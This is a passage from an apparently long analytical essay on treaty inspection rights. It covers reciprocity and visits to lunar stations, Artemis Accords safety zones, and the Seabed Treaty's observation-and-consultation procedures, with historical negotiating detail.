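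Under a stricter interpretation, reciprocity means that each state gives access only in return for access. B has nothing to offer, so A may refuse. This worried countries with small space programmes or none, because only the space powers could have used the right. Italian and Canadian delegates also asked what would happen if one state had a single station and another had five. On a very narrow view, the first state could visit only one of the five. Other delegations feared that a government with no interest in inspecting anyone could keep its own stations closed.

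The text favours the American interpretation. The American, Soviet and Japanese proposals in Geneva would all have limited visits to states active on celestial bodies, while Article XII gives the right to all parties. That change would have achieved little if a state still needed its own base to visit another's. Italy also thought its proposal already included reciprocity, although the proposal only required every state active in space to admit representatives of all the parties.

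However, the American interpretation may make the phrase about reciprocity almost redundant, and lawyers are usually reluctant to read a treaty that way. Goldberg argued that the treaty did not need to mention reciprocity because international law already let a state retaliate against a country that had refused it access. He also offered to accept the phrase only if everyone shared his interpretation, and it is not clear that they did. Dembling and Arons write that the delegates had "apparently" reached that understanding, but that the Soviet delegation never adequately defined reciprocity. Both worked for NASA, so they had no obvious reason to understate support for the American position. The Soviet Union later proposed the same formula for the seabed.

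B therefore has the better legal case, but A could defend a refusal without obviously acting in bad faith. The uncertainty matters most to countries without lunar bases, which are also the least able to retaliate.

### The Moon Agreement's clearer rule

The Moon Agreement of 1979 removes the problem by leaving out the reciprocity condition, so B could visit A's base even if B had nothing to open in return. Article 15 lets each party check that other parties' activities on the Moon comply with the agreement, and each party's vehicles and stations there must be open to the other parties. Visitors must still give reasonable notice so that the two sides can consult and take precautions.

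Article 15 also lets a state act alone, with another party's help or through the United Nations. The last two options would help a country that could not get to the Moon by itself. A party that suspects a violation may demand consultations, which the other state must begin without delay. If the talks fail, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General for help without the other's consent. The Outer Space Treaty has no comparable steps after a visit.

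The agreement's definition of the Moon includes orbits around it, so Article 15 arguably covers a station in lunar orbit. Some American critics objected that the agreement would give foreign governments a broader right to inspect US space facilities. But much of the opposition concerned resources, which the agreement calls the "common heritage of mankind". The National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement, describes a hearing at which a witness named Ratiner advised the United States not to sign until other governments had agreed on a definition of "common heritage" that protected American interests. In answer to a question from Senator Stevenson, Ratiner said the State Department could not negotiate a good definition.

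The Moon Agreement had only 17 parties after Saudi Arabia left in January 2024, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Its clearer inspection rule therefore does not bind the countries most likely to build the first bases.

### Why Apollo 12 does not count

No state appears to have visited another state's installation under Article XII since the treaty came into force in 1967. Nobody has built a permanent base on the Moon, and only 12 people, all American astronauts, have walked there, between 1969 and 1972.

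The closest thing to a visit took place in November 1969, when the Apollo 12 astronauts Pete Conrad and Alan Bean walked to Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had been on the Moon since April 1967. They photographed it and brought its camera and some other parts back to Earth for study. Article XII opens installations to representatives of *other* parties, and Surveyor 3 was American, so the astronauts were not using the treaty right. They did not need to give anyone notice, and they could take parts of the lander because their own government owned it.

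Apollo 12 showed that a crew can land near an old spacecraft and examine it closely. Conrad and Bean landed about 160 metres from Surveyor 3, which had stopped working, and scientists who studied the recovered parts found that dust thrown up by the landing had blasted the spacecraft's surface. The same damage could be serious for a working telescope or solar panel, so a host might want to consult before a visit.

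States can also examine one another's landing sites from lunar orbit, without visiting or giving notice. For example, an American orbiter has photographed Soviet and Chinese spacecraft on the surface. This fits Goldberg's expectation that a large violation would be hard to hide. As in Antarctica, though, photographs show only the outside of a building.

### What a visit would take

A crewed mission to the Moon costs billions of dollars, and few governments could justify one just to visit a rival's base. Visitors would also need to land far enough away to protect the base from dust, then walk or drive the rest of the way. A crew already on the Moon for other reasons could visit for much less. A robotic rover would be cheaper still and could inspect the base from outside, though a machine probably doesn't count as a "representative" with a right to go in.

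Visitors in spacesuits could inspect the outside of a base using their own supplies, but they would need the host's help to enter. Their suits would have to fit through the airlock, or their rover would need a compatible docking port. Visitors might also need time to adjust to the air inside, because moving too quickly from a higher pressure to a much lower one can cause decompression sickness.

The United States and the Soviet Union had to solve similar problems before an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit in July 1975. Apollo used pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz normally used ordinary air at full sea-level pressure. Engineers built a special module that served as an airlock between the two, and the Soviet crew lowered the pressure in their cabin. Although both sides wanted the visit, it took more than three years of cooperation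 after the governments agreed on the project in May 1972. An unwilling host on the Moon could cause long delays by withholding the dimensions of its airlock.

The host would also have to keep the visitors alive if something went wrong. Visitors use oxygen and need room in an emergency shelter, and a small base may have little of either to spare. The treaty requires astronauts to give astronauts from other countries "all possible assistance" in space. If a visitor's suit failed or their rover broke down, the host's crew would have to help, perhaps at some risk to themselves. So even an honest host has good reason to ask detailed questions before agreeing on a time.

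The duty to give notice does little to reduce the surprise of a visit from Earth, because other governments would see the launch and Apollo crews needed about three days to reach the Moon. Notice would matter much more if two countries had bases within driving distance of each other. A team could then arrive in a few hours, so a few days' notice would give the host extra time to hide small items, as a courtesy call can in Antarctica.

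## Do safety zones on the Moon limit the right to visit?

Safety zones do not formally limit the right to visit a Moon station, but a host could use one to delay visitors or keep them at a distance. Under the Artemis Accords, a safety zone is an area in which states notify one another and coordinate, and access to it stays free. But the Accords set no maximum size for a zone and no deadline for finishing coordination, so the effect on visits depends largely on whether the host treats a visitor's notice as information or as a request for permission.

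### What the signatories promise

Eight countries signed NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020) on 13 October 2020. The text describes the Accords as a "political commitment", so they are not a treaty and cannot override one. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October 2026, according to Shaw's *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (2026).

The Accords define a safety zone as the area where an activity or an accident "could reasonably cause harmful interference". The state running the activity decides the zone's size, using accepted science and engineering. It must adjust the zone when its operations change and end it when they stop, and it should promptly tell the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General each time. The other signatories promise to give notice and coordinate before operating inside the zone.

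Signatories to the Artemis Accords promise that when they use safety zones, they will respect "free access to all areas of celestial bodies" and the rest of the Outer Space Treaty, including the right to visit under Article XII. A signatory therefore cannot cite the Accords as a reason to turn a visitor away.

These promises don't cover every country or every zone. Only signatories can ask one another to explain the basis for a zone. *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026) points out that the Accords also apply only to governments' civil activities, not to national security. If a defence ministry declared a zone, the Outer Space Treaty would still bind it but the Accords' limits would not, even though military sites are what the right to visit should help to expose.

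China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords. In 2021 they announced a joint project, the International Lunar Research Station, and China has since set up an organisation for it with its own signatories. *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* describes this organisation as the Chinese equivalent of the Accords. Thailand has joined both groups. In May 2020, before the Accords opened for signature, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, compared the American plan to an invasion. So the two countries most likely to build near the Americans have not agreed to recognise American safety zones or to limit the size of their own.

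### How far does the dust fly?

The best practical argument for safety zones is the damage that lander exhaust can do. Soil thrown up by Apollo 12's landing hit the Surveyor 3 probe at between 300 metres and 2 kilometres per second, according to *Cratering of Soil by Impinging Jets of Gas* (2021). It left hundreds of tiny pits, and dust blew into the camera through an inspection hole. The same spray could jam the joints of a working rover. In simulations described in *Scaling of Erosion Rate in Subsonic Jet Experiments* (Metzger, Lane, Immer et al., 2021), the sand typically travelled at about 1 kilometre per second. A grain at that speed has 400 times the energy it would have in ordinary sandblasting.

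NASA issued guidance in 2011 on protecting the Apollo sites. It recommends that visitors stay at least 75 metres from the Apollo 11 descent stage, as Universe Today reported, and that spacecraft land at least 2 kilometres from the site. *Protecting the Apollo Sites* advises craft that hop across the surface on rockets to stay above 40 metres within the same 2 kilometres.

Suppose state A has a base with a safety zone 2 kilometres in radius, and state B wants to visit. B tells A where and when it plans to land, and A replies with its own flight schedule. B lands outside the zone, preferably behind a ridge, and its crew drive the rest of the way in perhaps a quarter of an hour. If one of A's landers is due, the crew wait until it has landed. A rover throws up dust far more slowly than a lander's exhaust does, so A has no dust-related reason to stop it. The dust hazard justifies controlling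 where and when rockets fire, for a few minutes at a time, but not keeping people on foot or in rovers away from the base for years.

Two kilometres is also a compromise, because some of the dust travels farther. *The Damage to Lunar Orbiting Spacecraft Caused by the Ejecta* (2023) models a 41-tonne lander and finds that most of the ejected material leaves at 1 to 3 degrees above the horizontal. With no air to slow it, a grain that leaves at 1 kilometre per second and clears the surrounding hills would land roughly 30 to 100 kilometres away. With a hydrogen-burning engine, the finest dust reaches about 4.5 kilometres per second, fast enough to escape the Moon's gravity.

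A host could therefore cite credible physics to support a zone of 2 kilometres or one of 50, which would cover 625 times as much ground. Engineers can calculate how much dust arrives at each distance, but somebody has to decide how much damage is acceptable, and under the Accords the host decides first. The host of a busy base could also argue for more room than a single lander needs, since *Protecting the Apollo Sites* notes that the damage adds up with each landing. But a host that built a landing pad or a wall of soil could manage with a smaller zone.

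Unlike a safety zone, which ends when the operation does, a boundary around a historic lander could last indefinitely. Article XII opens "equipment" to visits and makes no exception for old equipment, so a strict boundary could block visits that the treaty allows. NASA's boundaries are only recommendations, and its *Lunar Landing and Operations Policy Analysis* (2022) advised restraint in naming new heritage sites.

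### Due regard or occupation?

Supporters of safety zones rely on Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to act with "due regard" for other parties' interests. A state must also consult the other parties before any activity it has reason to believe could cause harmful interference. Article IX does not specify how close activities can be before they interfere with each other, and a safety zone defines that distance in advance. Supporters can also argue that Article XII already requires visitors to a Moon station to give notice and take precautions, so coordinating inside a zone adds little to their obligations.

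That argument works well for entering a station but less well for observing it from outside. Article I arguably lets a rover crew drive up to a foreign base and photograph it unannounced. Inside a safety zone, the crew would be expected to give notice first, and the host would have time to cover anything it wanted to hide.

Critics rely on Article II, which says that no state may appropriate any part of the Moon, including "by means of use or occupation". A zone around a permanent base could last as long as the base does, possibly for decades. If other countries always needed permission to enter and the host sometimes refused, the host would control land that it is not allowed to own. The host could also stop visitors from reaching the station, so their right to enter it under Article XII would mean very little. Hosts would then have the veto over visits that the Soviet Union failed to get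 in 1966.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Open Lunar Foundation's *Safety Zones for Lunar Activities* found that people use "safety zone" for anything from a "keep-out" area that protects security or economic interests to a simple way of registering an activity and its dangers. The Accords describe a zone for giving notice and avoiding conflict, which is near the milder end, so supporters have the better case on the text. Critics are concerned about what a host could do with a zone, and the text offers little protection against that. If two governments disagree about whether a zone is reasonable, they can consult, but nobody has the authority to decide between them.

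### Whose law applies in a habitat?

A state can have legal authority over a Moon base without owning the ground under it. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty lets a state keep jurisdiction over the space objects it has registered and the people on board. Von der Dunk (2020), in *For All Moonkind*, explains that this still applies when the object becomes part of a permanent habitat. He expects that builders would also own structures made from lunar materials, although this isn't explicit in any treaty.

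American law would therefore apply inside an American habitat, and visitors would have to follow it. But a state cannot normally use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so a rule against trespassing or against showing foreigners sensitive technology would not cancel the right to visit.

The host has much less authority outside the walls. It keeps jurisdiction over its own crew and vehicles, but not over a foreign crew driving across its safety zone. It could complain to their government or ask for consultations. If it tried to arrest them for crossing the boundary, it would be treating the land as its territory, which would strongly support the critics' argument under Article II.

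Von der Dunk mainly asks when a long stay turns into sovereignty. He compares a lunar settlement most closely to a satellite, which may occupy an orbital position for two or three decades without anyone regarding the position as national property. But he doubts that a similar time limit would work on the Moon, because forcing people out of their homes is much harder than retiring a satellite. He suggests letting a settlement stay as long as people continuously live there. If they abandoned it, other states could use the site after a few years.

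Von der Dunk argues that visits would let other states check whether a settlement was gradually becoming national territory, as well as whether it was peaceful. That makes it more important that safety zones do not weaken the right to visit. The state with the strongest reason to keep visitors out could be the one whose control over an area most needs checking.

### Reactors and "keep-out zones"

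In 2025 the American government itself began to warn about zones that exclude others. Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, signed a directive on 31 July to speed up work on a lunar nuclear reactor. The directive, reproduced in NASA Watch's *Let's Do Nukes on the Moon*, says that China and Russia had announced plans for a joint reactor by the mid-2030s, and that the first country to build one "could potentially declare a keep-out zone", which could seriously hinder American plans for a presence on the Moon.

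Duffy was blunter in public that August. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NASA, DOE solidify collaboration on a lunar surface reactor*, he described a part of the Moon with both ice and sunlight and said, "We want to get there first and claim that for America." Article II forbids such a claim if he meant it literally. He may only have meant that the United States should start using the area first, but a rival would have reason to wonder how freely it could visit afterwards.

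Scientific American explains how a reactor could keep other states away without any claim of ownership. Other states must show due regard for sensitive equipment, so whoever installs it first can ask them to stay away from it. But the equipment's owner must also show due regard to other states, and Article IX does not let the owner ban visitors. The directive is better evidence of what officials feared a rival might do unchallenged than of what the law allows.

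Radiation is a longer-lasting hazard than dust, because a reactor may run for years. But its operator can reduce the danger by burying the reactor or piling soil around it, so the size of the zone would depend partly on how much the operator was willing to spend on shielding. The directive called for a reactor of at least 100 kilowatts, ready to launch by the end of 2029, and encouraged designs that could serve both civil and defence purposes. A rival would obviously want to inspect a reactor that powered military equipment, and its owner could plausibly refuse on safety grounds.

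### What the UN talks have reached

Governments are discussing how to share information about lunar activities, but they have not agreed on rules for safety zones. In 2024, the UN's committee on outer space set up an action team on consultation about lunar activities, and its discussions continued in 2025. A separate working group has drafted a template for reporting under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, under which states agree to tell the UN, as far as practicable, about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities.

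The International Institute of Space Law's *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty*, written to support these talks, counts only a little over sixty submissions that refer to the article. States rarely report military missions, and they usually describe only the civilian side of the dual-use missions they report. Antarctic reporting has similar gaps, and on the Moon they would leave a visitor with little to compare a station against. The institute suggests letting states report missions while still planning them. It also wants states to clarify when sharing information is enough and when Article IX requires them to consult, the same distinction that safety zones are meant to make.

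The Accords' signatories met in Sydney in September 2025 and discussed being open about launch dates, landing locations and the general nature of missions, according to NASA. They held another workshop in Lima in May 2026. But China and Russia are not signatories, so any understanding they reach would leave out the countries with which the United States is most likely to have a dispute.

### What would settle the question?

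There may not be much time to agree on rules before crews return to the Moon. Artemis III is now a test of docking with commercial landers, and Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that it is on track for mid-2027. Artemis IV should make the program's first crewed landing in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Plans 2027 Orion Docking Tests Ahead of Planned 2028 Moon Landing* (2026), though NASA has yet to choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. China aims to land its first astronauts around 2030, as Astronomy's *Sean Duffy accelerates plan for lunar nuclear reactor* notes, but both landing dates could slip.

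The simplest improvement would be for states to agree on how many days' notice a visitor must give and how long the host has to reply. A host that postponed a visit would have to offer another date. This would allow for real emergencies while making it harder to delay a visit indefinitely.

A maximum zone size would be harder to agree on, because protecting a telescope from rocket exhaust takes far more distance than keeping a rover from hitting it. States could instead set separate maximums, large for landing and smaller for driving and walking, and require the host to publish the calculation behind each one.

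Even with rules, the meaning of "coordination" would remain open until somebody tested it. How states apply a treaty can affect how lawyers later interpret it, so the first requested visit could matter more than another statement of principle. That visit could take place before there is a permanent base, since Article XII also covers equipment and vehicles. For example, an American or Chinese crew could give notice that they wanted to approach the other country's robotic lander. If the host replied with a safe landing distance and a route, it would be treating the zone as the Accords describe, but if it refused outright, other governments would have good reason to call the area a keep-out zone.

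## Why does the Seabed Treaty rely on observation and consultation?

The Seabed Treaty relies on observation and consultation largely because the United States refused to open underwater installations to foreign inspectors. American negotiators argued that entering a structure on the deep seabed would be dangerous and unnecessary. Coastal states worried that foreign ships would use verification as an excuse to explore their continental shelves, the seabed off their shores whose resources they alone may exploit. Under the compromise, any party may observe another's activities, but a closer check usually needs the suspected state's agreement.

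### Article III, step by step

Article III of the *Seabed Treaty* sets out a sequence:

1. Any party may observe another party's activities on the seabed beyond the 12-mile coastal zone, as long as it does not interfere with them.
2. If it still has "reasonable doubts", it must consult the state responsible.
3. If the doubts persist, it must notify all the other parties. The states concerned must then cooperate on whatever further checks they can agree on, which may include an inspection.
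4. The state that started the further checks must send the other parties a report.
5. If a serious question remains, any party may take it to the UN Security Council.

A state suspected of a violation must hold talks but can refuse an inspection, because its duty to cooperate covers only procedures "as may be agreed". The coastal state, other parties in the region and any party that asks may join the talks and any agreed checks. The treaty sets no deadlines, so the suspected state could prolong the talks.

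The last step is an appeal to the Security Council, where every declared nuclear power had a veto when the treaty came into force in May 1972. Each could therefore block action against itself, but an appeal would still make the accusation public. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, said during the negotiations that a state could go to the Council without consulting anyone first.

### An unidentified structure 40 miles offshore

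Suppose a survey ship from state B finds an unmarked steel structure on the seabed 40 nautical miles off the coast of state C. The site is 28 nautical miles beyond the coastal zone, so Article III applies. B may sail over the structure, map it with sonar and lower a camera. The treaty does not require B to tell C first, even though the structure stands on C's continental shelf.

B cannot tell whose structure it is, so it has to notify C and the other parties in the region and make inquiries. Suppose state D replies that it owns the structure and uses it for research. B and D must then consult. D might offer plans, photographs or a visit. If D offers no evidence for its claim, B can alert the other parties and go to the Security Council, but it cannot insist on opening the structure.

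If no state admits to owning a suspicious installation on the seabed, the party that suspects a violation may inspect it without anyone's consent. That party must invite the coastal state, the other parties in the region and any other party that wants to help, but it can go ahead if they all decline. An owner that keeps quiet therefore loses its say over the inspection, which gives an honest owner a good reason to come forward. A state that had put a nuclear weapon there might prefer losing control of the inspection to admitting what it had done.

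Even then, the treaty gives B no right to remove the structure. The United States told Mexico in 1985 that the treaty does not deal with removing or destroying anything found on the seabed, including a nuclear weapon, according to the US Department of State's *Status of the Seabed Disarmament Treaty*.

If the structure were 8 miles from C's coast, B would have no right to observe it under Article III. Most states now claim 12 miles of territorial waters, and the treaty's ban does not apply to the seabed beneath them. C could lawfully put a nuclear weapon there, or let an ally do so.

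### The access Moscow offered and Washington refused

The Soviet Union first proposed much more access than the treaty gives. Its draft of 18 March 1969 would have banned all military uses of the seabed and, following Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, opened every seabed installation beyond 12 miles to other parties on the basis of reciprocity.

As FAS explains, the United States refused, arguing that rules made for the Moon would not suit the seabed, where many governments already claimed jurisdiction and many kinds of activity were under way. It also thought that checking for every kind of weapon would be almost impossible.

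Some American officials did not want any treaty. In a document printed in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that the country's own means of verification were inadequate to ensure compliance. They also thought a ban would favour the Soviet Union, which had an advantage in basing weapons on land but only limited access to the deep oceans. But the US arms control agency wanted to answer the Soviet proposal. Keeny and Halperin wrote in a White House staff memo, *Seabed Nuclear Arms Control Item for RG Meeting April 25*, that the agency saw an American draft as the only effective response.

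The American draft of 22 May 1969 banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the seabed beyond a three-mile coastal band. It also gave parties a right to observe. *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* explains that a three-mile band would leave enough room for research and development while extending the ban to as much of the seabed as was practical. The band would also let NATO members put weapons in one another's territorial waters, with the coastal state's consent.

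James Leonard, the American delegate in Geneva, defended the refusal to grant a right to enter foreign installations or open up their equipment. He distinguished this from going close to an installation, which ships could already do under the freedom of the high seas, provided they did not interfere. Leonard warned that forcing a way in could destroy the installation and kill people. At 4,000 metres, a typical depth for the open ocean, the pressure is about 400 times that at the surface. Few vehicles could reach such depths.

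Leonard added that inspectors would not need to enter a site. A few hidden warheads would hardly be worth the risk of breaking the treaty, and a force large enough to matter would need unusual engineering and a visible fleet of support ships. Even if a state finished building before anyone noticed, he thought the site's shape and operation would reveal the violation.

The United States also had secrets to protect, because a right of access could have let Soviet inspectors examine its submarine-detection sensors on the ocean floor. In *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State*, the department accepted the phrase "right to verify" only if the negotiating record made clear that nobody gained access to seabed installations and that nobody had to disclose activities the treaty allowed. Water pressure might explain the first condition, but the second makes sense only if some lawful activities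 were secret.

By then the Soviet Union had dropped its demand for access. Its negotiators wanted the word "verification" instead of the American "observation", because most governments that had taken a position preferred it. But according to the State Department, the negotiators conceded that nobody would be allowed into the installations. On 7 October 1969 Roshchin presented a joint Soviet and American draft to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva.

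### What the coastal states wanted

Other governments soon noticed how limited the "right to verify" was. At the committee's next meeting, the Canadian delegate, George Ignatieff, complained that the phrase was open to several interpretations, some not very reassuring. The draft let a state observe and then consult, but did not specify what would happen if consultations failed.

Canada tried to fill the gap with a working paper. If consultations failed, a worried state could give notice that it wanted to inspect the installation without interfering with its work. If the owner would not cooperate, the state could go to the Security Council, and as a last resort it should get access. A country without the necessary technology could ask for help through the UN Secretary-General. Canada also wanted coastal states to receive notice before anyone carried out checks on their continental shelves,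 and to take part on terms acceptable to both sides.

India's delegate, Husain, put the objection more sharply. He asked how another state could know what a nuclear power had placed on the seabed if that power did not have to disclose what it was doing or let anyone in.

Leonard opposed special procedures for coastal states because he thought they would restrict the freedom of the high seas and have "adverse security implications". He also doubted that a foreign state could exploit a continental shelf while claiming to verify the treaty. Exploitation would take many people and a great deal of equipment, and a "ghost ship in the night" could not do it in an hour or two. His argument was reasonable for oil drilling, but it did little to reassure a government worried about a foreign ship mapping its shelf, since a survey needs only a ship with the right instruments, which can leave with the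 results.

The law of the sea allowed a 500-metre safety zone around some installations on the continental shelf. Critics also feared that a state could use such a zone to keep observers away, a concern familiar from the debate over safety zones on the Moon. Leonard replied that a violator was unlikely to draw attention to its site by declaring a zone, and that others could still watch from outside.

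Brazil wanted a way to settle disputes over the continental shelf. In its working paper of September 1969, it anticipated disagreements about what an installation was for, who was responsible for it, and checks made in the waters above a state's shelf. Brazil's delegate, Frazão, complained that the joint draft paid too little attention to smaller states and might expose them to new risks. The final treaty has no procedure for settling disputes apart from consultation and the Security Council.

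Canada had more success with the revised draft of 23 April 1970, which added further checks, a role for countries in the region and an appeal to the Security Council. According to Leonard, this draft included everything in Canada's second paper, from November 1969, except UN procedures and the Secretary-General's help. But Nigeria complained that the second paper was weaker than the first, particularly on inspection of the continental shelf. The final text restored a general reference to UN procedures but not the right of access as a last resort.

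Paragraph 6 of Article III requires anyone carrying out checks to show "due regard" for coastal states' rights to explore and exploit the shelf. In the example above, C could object if B's equipment damaged a pipeline or if B used its visit to prospect for oil. C could also join any consultations, but it could not stop B from looking at the structure just because it was on C's shelf.

This satisfied most governments. The UN General Assembly approved the text on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with El Salvador and Peru voting against and Ecuador and France abstaining. The three Latin American countries all claimed rights out to 200 miles, so they had more reason than most to dislike a rule that let foreign ships observe the seabed beyond 12 miles from the coast.

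### Declarations that reopened the argument

Several coastal states later tried to gain through declarations what they had not won in the negotiations. The UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List* reproduces these declarations.

| State and year | What it declared | Response |
|---|---|---|
| **Canada, 1972** | It may inspect or remove any weapon or device on its shelf | The United States agreed only that the treaty left existing rights unchanged |
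| **India, 1973** | It may also destroy such devices, and no other state may use its shelf for military purposes | The United States replied that exclusive shelf rights cover only natural resources |
| **Yugoslavia, 1974** | States must notify the coastal state before observing from the waters above its shelf | Britain and the United States rejected this |
| **Mexico, 1984** | It may remove or destroy any military equipment on its shelf | The United States, West Germany and Australia disputed this |
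| **Brazil, 1988** | "Observation" covers only what a ship observes in the normal course of navigation | The United States and West Germany disagreed |

Brazil's interpretation, under which states could observe only in the course of a normal voyage, would have made the biggest difference to verification. A ship on its normal route might notice a platform above the surface, but hardly ever a structure on the seabed. A state that suspected something 40 miles off the Brazilian coast could not have sent a ship to search. The United States replied in 1989 that states could observe whether or not they were on a normal voyage, and that this right was "not subject to unilateral coastal state restriction", according to the US Department of State. The treaty's text favours the American view, because Article III gives a right to verify through observation and mentions no such limit.

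The Canadian, Indian and Mexican declarations are mainly about conventional equipment, which the treaty does not ban. If India had the right to destroy any military device on its continental shelf, it could destroy an American submarine sensor there. The treaty cannot settle whether coastal states have that right. Article IV leaves every party's position on the law of the sea unchanged, so each side can cite the treaty without conceding anything.

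The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea strengthened coastal states' position. It gave them wider control over installations and research off their coasts, and extended the legal continental shelf of many to 200 miles or more. Governments still disagree about how freely foreign militaries may operate in these waters, so a state that sent a ship to observe a suspicious structure could expect a protest even if it had the better legal case.

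### Who could actually look?

Under paragraph 5 of Article III, a party may check compliance "using its own means", but in 1971 only a few navies could search the deep seabed. Other states may get help from another party or use "appropriate international procedures" within the UN.

Neither help from another party nor UN procedures offers much to a state that can't search the seabed itself. No party has a duty to help, and the states best able to search the seabed were also those most likely to have put something on it. A small country that suspected the Soviet Union could have asked the United States for help, or the Soviet Union if it suspected the United States. It would then have had to trust a rival of the accused to report honestly and to reveal what its sensors had found. The treaty doesn't say what the UN procedures are, and the UN had no ships or sensors of its own.

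The Dutch delegate admitted in 1977 that his country could not detect a violation and depended on the great powers for information. He thought this was acceptable for such a limited treaty, but not for more ambitious agreements, and he repeated a Dutch proposal for an international disarmament agency. In 1969 Czechoslovakia had argued against a permanent control body, saying that it would be expensive and that nobody knew how it would operate on the ocean floor.

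### Three review conferences and no complaints

The parties reviewed the treaty in Geneva in 1977, 1983 and 1989, and no formal complaint under Article III appears in the record. The 1977 conference noted "with satisfaction" that no state had needed to use paragraphs 2 to 5, which cover consultation and the steps that follow it. It made no such statement about paragraph 1, the right to observe, which states can use without telling anyone.

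Delegates drew different conclusions from this. The Soviet Union told the conference that all parties had kept their obligations. The United States had no evidence of a violation but acknowledged that Article III's effectiveness had not been tested in practice. Romania said that nobody had reported a violation but that it was hard to be sure. The treaty did not require governments to share what they knew about underwater technology, so most delegates had no way of judging.

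Japan proposed a group of experts who could establish the facts before a dispute reached the Security Council. Canada supported the idea but doubted that anyone would ever test the treaty's procedures. It also warned that Article III should not become a precedent for other kinds of agreement. The conference agreed only that states could set up a group of experts if they wanted to, which they could already do without its agreement.

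States disagreed more about technology in 1983. The treaty's three depositary governments, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, reported no developments that affected it. Sweden listed several. A state could build a movable chamber containing missiles inside its own territorial waters, then tow it out in a crisis and lower it to the seabed. Oil companies were installing air-filled chambers on the seabed that might also have military uses. Small remote-controlled vehicles were improving quickly. The depositaries were right that nobody had shown these systems to be weapons, but their claim that nothing relevant had changed was hard to believe.

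In 1989 the parties again concluded that everyone had kept the ban, according to the UN General Assembly draft resolution *General and Complete Disarmament* (1989). They also confirmed that they had put no nuclear weapons on the seabed outside the treaty's area and did not intend to. This statement covered the coastal strip, where nobody has a right to check it.

The same draft included a request that the UN Secretary-General report every three years on technology relevant to verification, including technology with both civilian and military uses. A UN *Report of the Secretary-General* (1992) on preventing an arms race on the seabed was five pages long and passed on replies from governments. The parties agreed to hold their next review no earlier than 1996 but have never held it.

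The Seabed Treaty's clean record rests on governments' own statements and on whatever a few navies knew and chose to reveal. It is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than the record from Antarctica, where inspectors went into the buildings.

### What can sensors and drones find now?

Today's equipment can find and photograph seabed objects that most states could not have found or photographed in 1971, but only if the searcher has some idea where to look. Building work is the easiest to detect. Satellites can detect a ship that stays in one place for days while its crew lowers heavy equipment, and underwater microphones can pick up drilling and engines from far away. This supports Leonard's argument that a large project would attract attention. A silent structure is much harder to find once the work is finished.

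Sonar from a ship gives only a coarse picture of the deep seabed. In water 4,000 metres deep, a ship's sonar beam one degree wide covers a patch of seabed about 70 metres across, so it could easily miss something the size of a house. The same beam from a drone 50 metres above the bottom covers a patch less than a metre across. More advanced sonars on such drones can show details of a few centimetres.

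But drones scan the seabed slowly. A drone that scans a strip 400 metres wide at two metres per second covers about 70 square kilometres a day. The ocean floor covers roughly 360 million square kilometres, so a thousand such drones would need about 14 years to scan it once, even if they never stopped to recharge.

Even with a good clue, finding an object on the seabed can take a long time. The Argentine submarine San Juan sank in November 2017, and underwater microphones recorded a sound that helped narrow the search. A private company's drones found the wreck only a year later, about 900 metres down. The submarine was 66 metres long, and nobody was trying to hide it.

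Private companies now hire out this equipment, so a small state could observe the seabed itself without asking a superpower for help. The coastal state or a rival navy might still interfere. In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines while the crew that had launched it were trying to recover it. China returned it five days later. The drone was not checking compliance with the Seabed Treaty, but one that was could also be seized.

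The hardest task is finding out what is inside a structure. Leonard was confident that observers could tell a banned nuclear launcher from a lawful conventional one without going inside. But the British minister Lord Chalfont inferred from another of Leonard's statements in 1969 that the two kinds of launcher might be very similar, or even identical. A radiation detector would not help much, because water absorbs the radiation from a warhead within a few metres and the casing could block much of the rest.

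An observer might therefore need to open the structure, which is much more practical now than it was in 1969. Oil companies routinely use remote-controlled machines to turn valves and cut steel at depths no diver could survive. A machine could still damage the installation, but it would not risk an inspector's life. A government that refused access today would have to rely more on the argument the United States made only in private, that some lawful equipment on the seabed is secret.

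## Why did rival states accept inspection in these places?

Rival states accepted inspection in Antarctica and visits on the Moon mainly because foreigners would learn almost nothing there that could help them in a war. Agreement was also easier because no state had to let inspectors into land that its rivals recognised as its own, both sides got the same access, and some American officials hoped Antarctica would set a precedent. On the deep seabed, where it had secret equipment, the United States refused to let inspectors in. The Moon fits this explanation less well, because the right to visit is weaker there than in Antarctica even though nobody had anything there to hide.

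### Little to hide

The Soviet Union objected to inspection in some places but accepted it in others. In 1959, it signed the Antarctic Treaty and also proposed a plan for general disarmament to the United Nations. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that the plan treated inspections as necessary but warned that they would also reveal information harmful to a state's security. That worry was reasonable for Soviet missile sites but hardly applied to Antarctic weather stations.

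An inspection of a few hours can't have seemed much of a threat to the Antarctic stations, because foreigners had already lived in them. An American meteorologist spent the winter of 1957 at the Soviet base Mirny, and a Soviet colleague spent it at an American base, Little America.

American officials also worried about their own secrets. In 1951 the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons, but would also expose more sensitive American information. It recommended limiting inspections to protect that information, even though it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

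A more cynical version of this argument is that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Outer Space Treaty to give up weapons in space because such weapons were hard to build and missiles on Earth did the job better. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, describes this view as popular but argues that it leaves out the lawyers and developing countries that wanted real limits.

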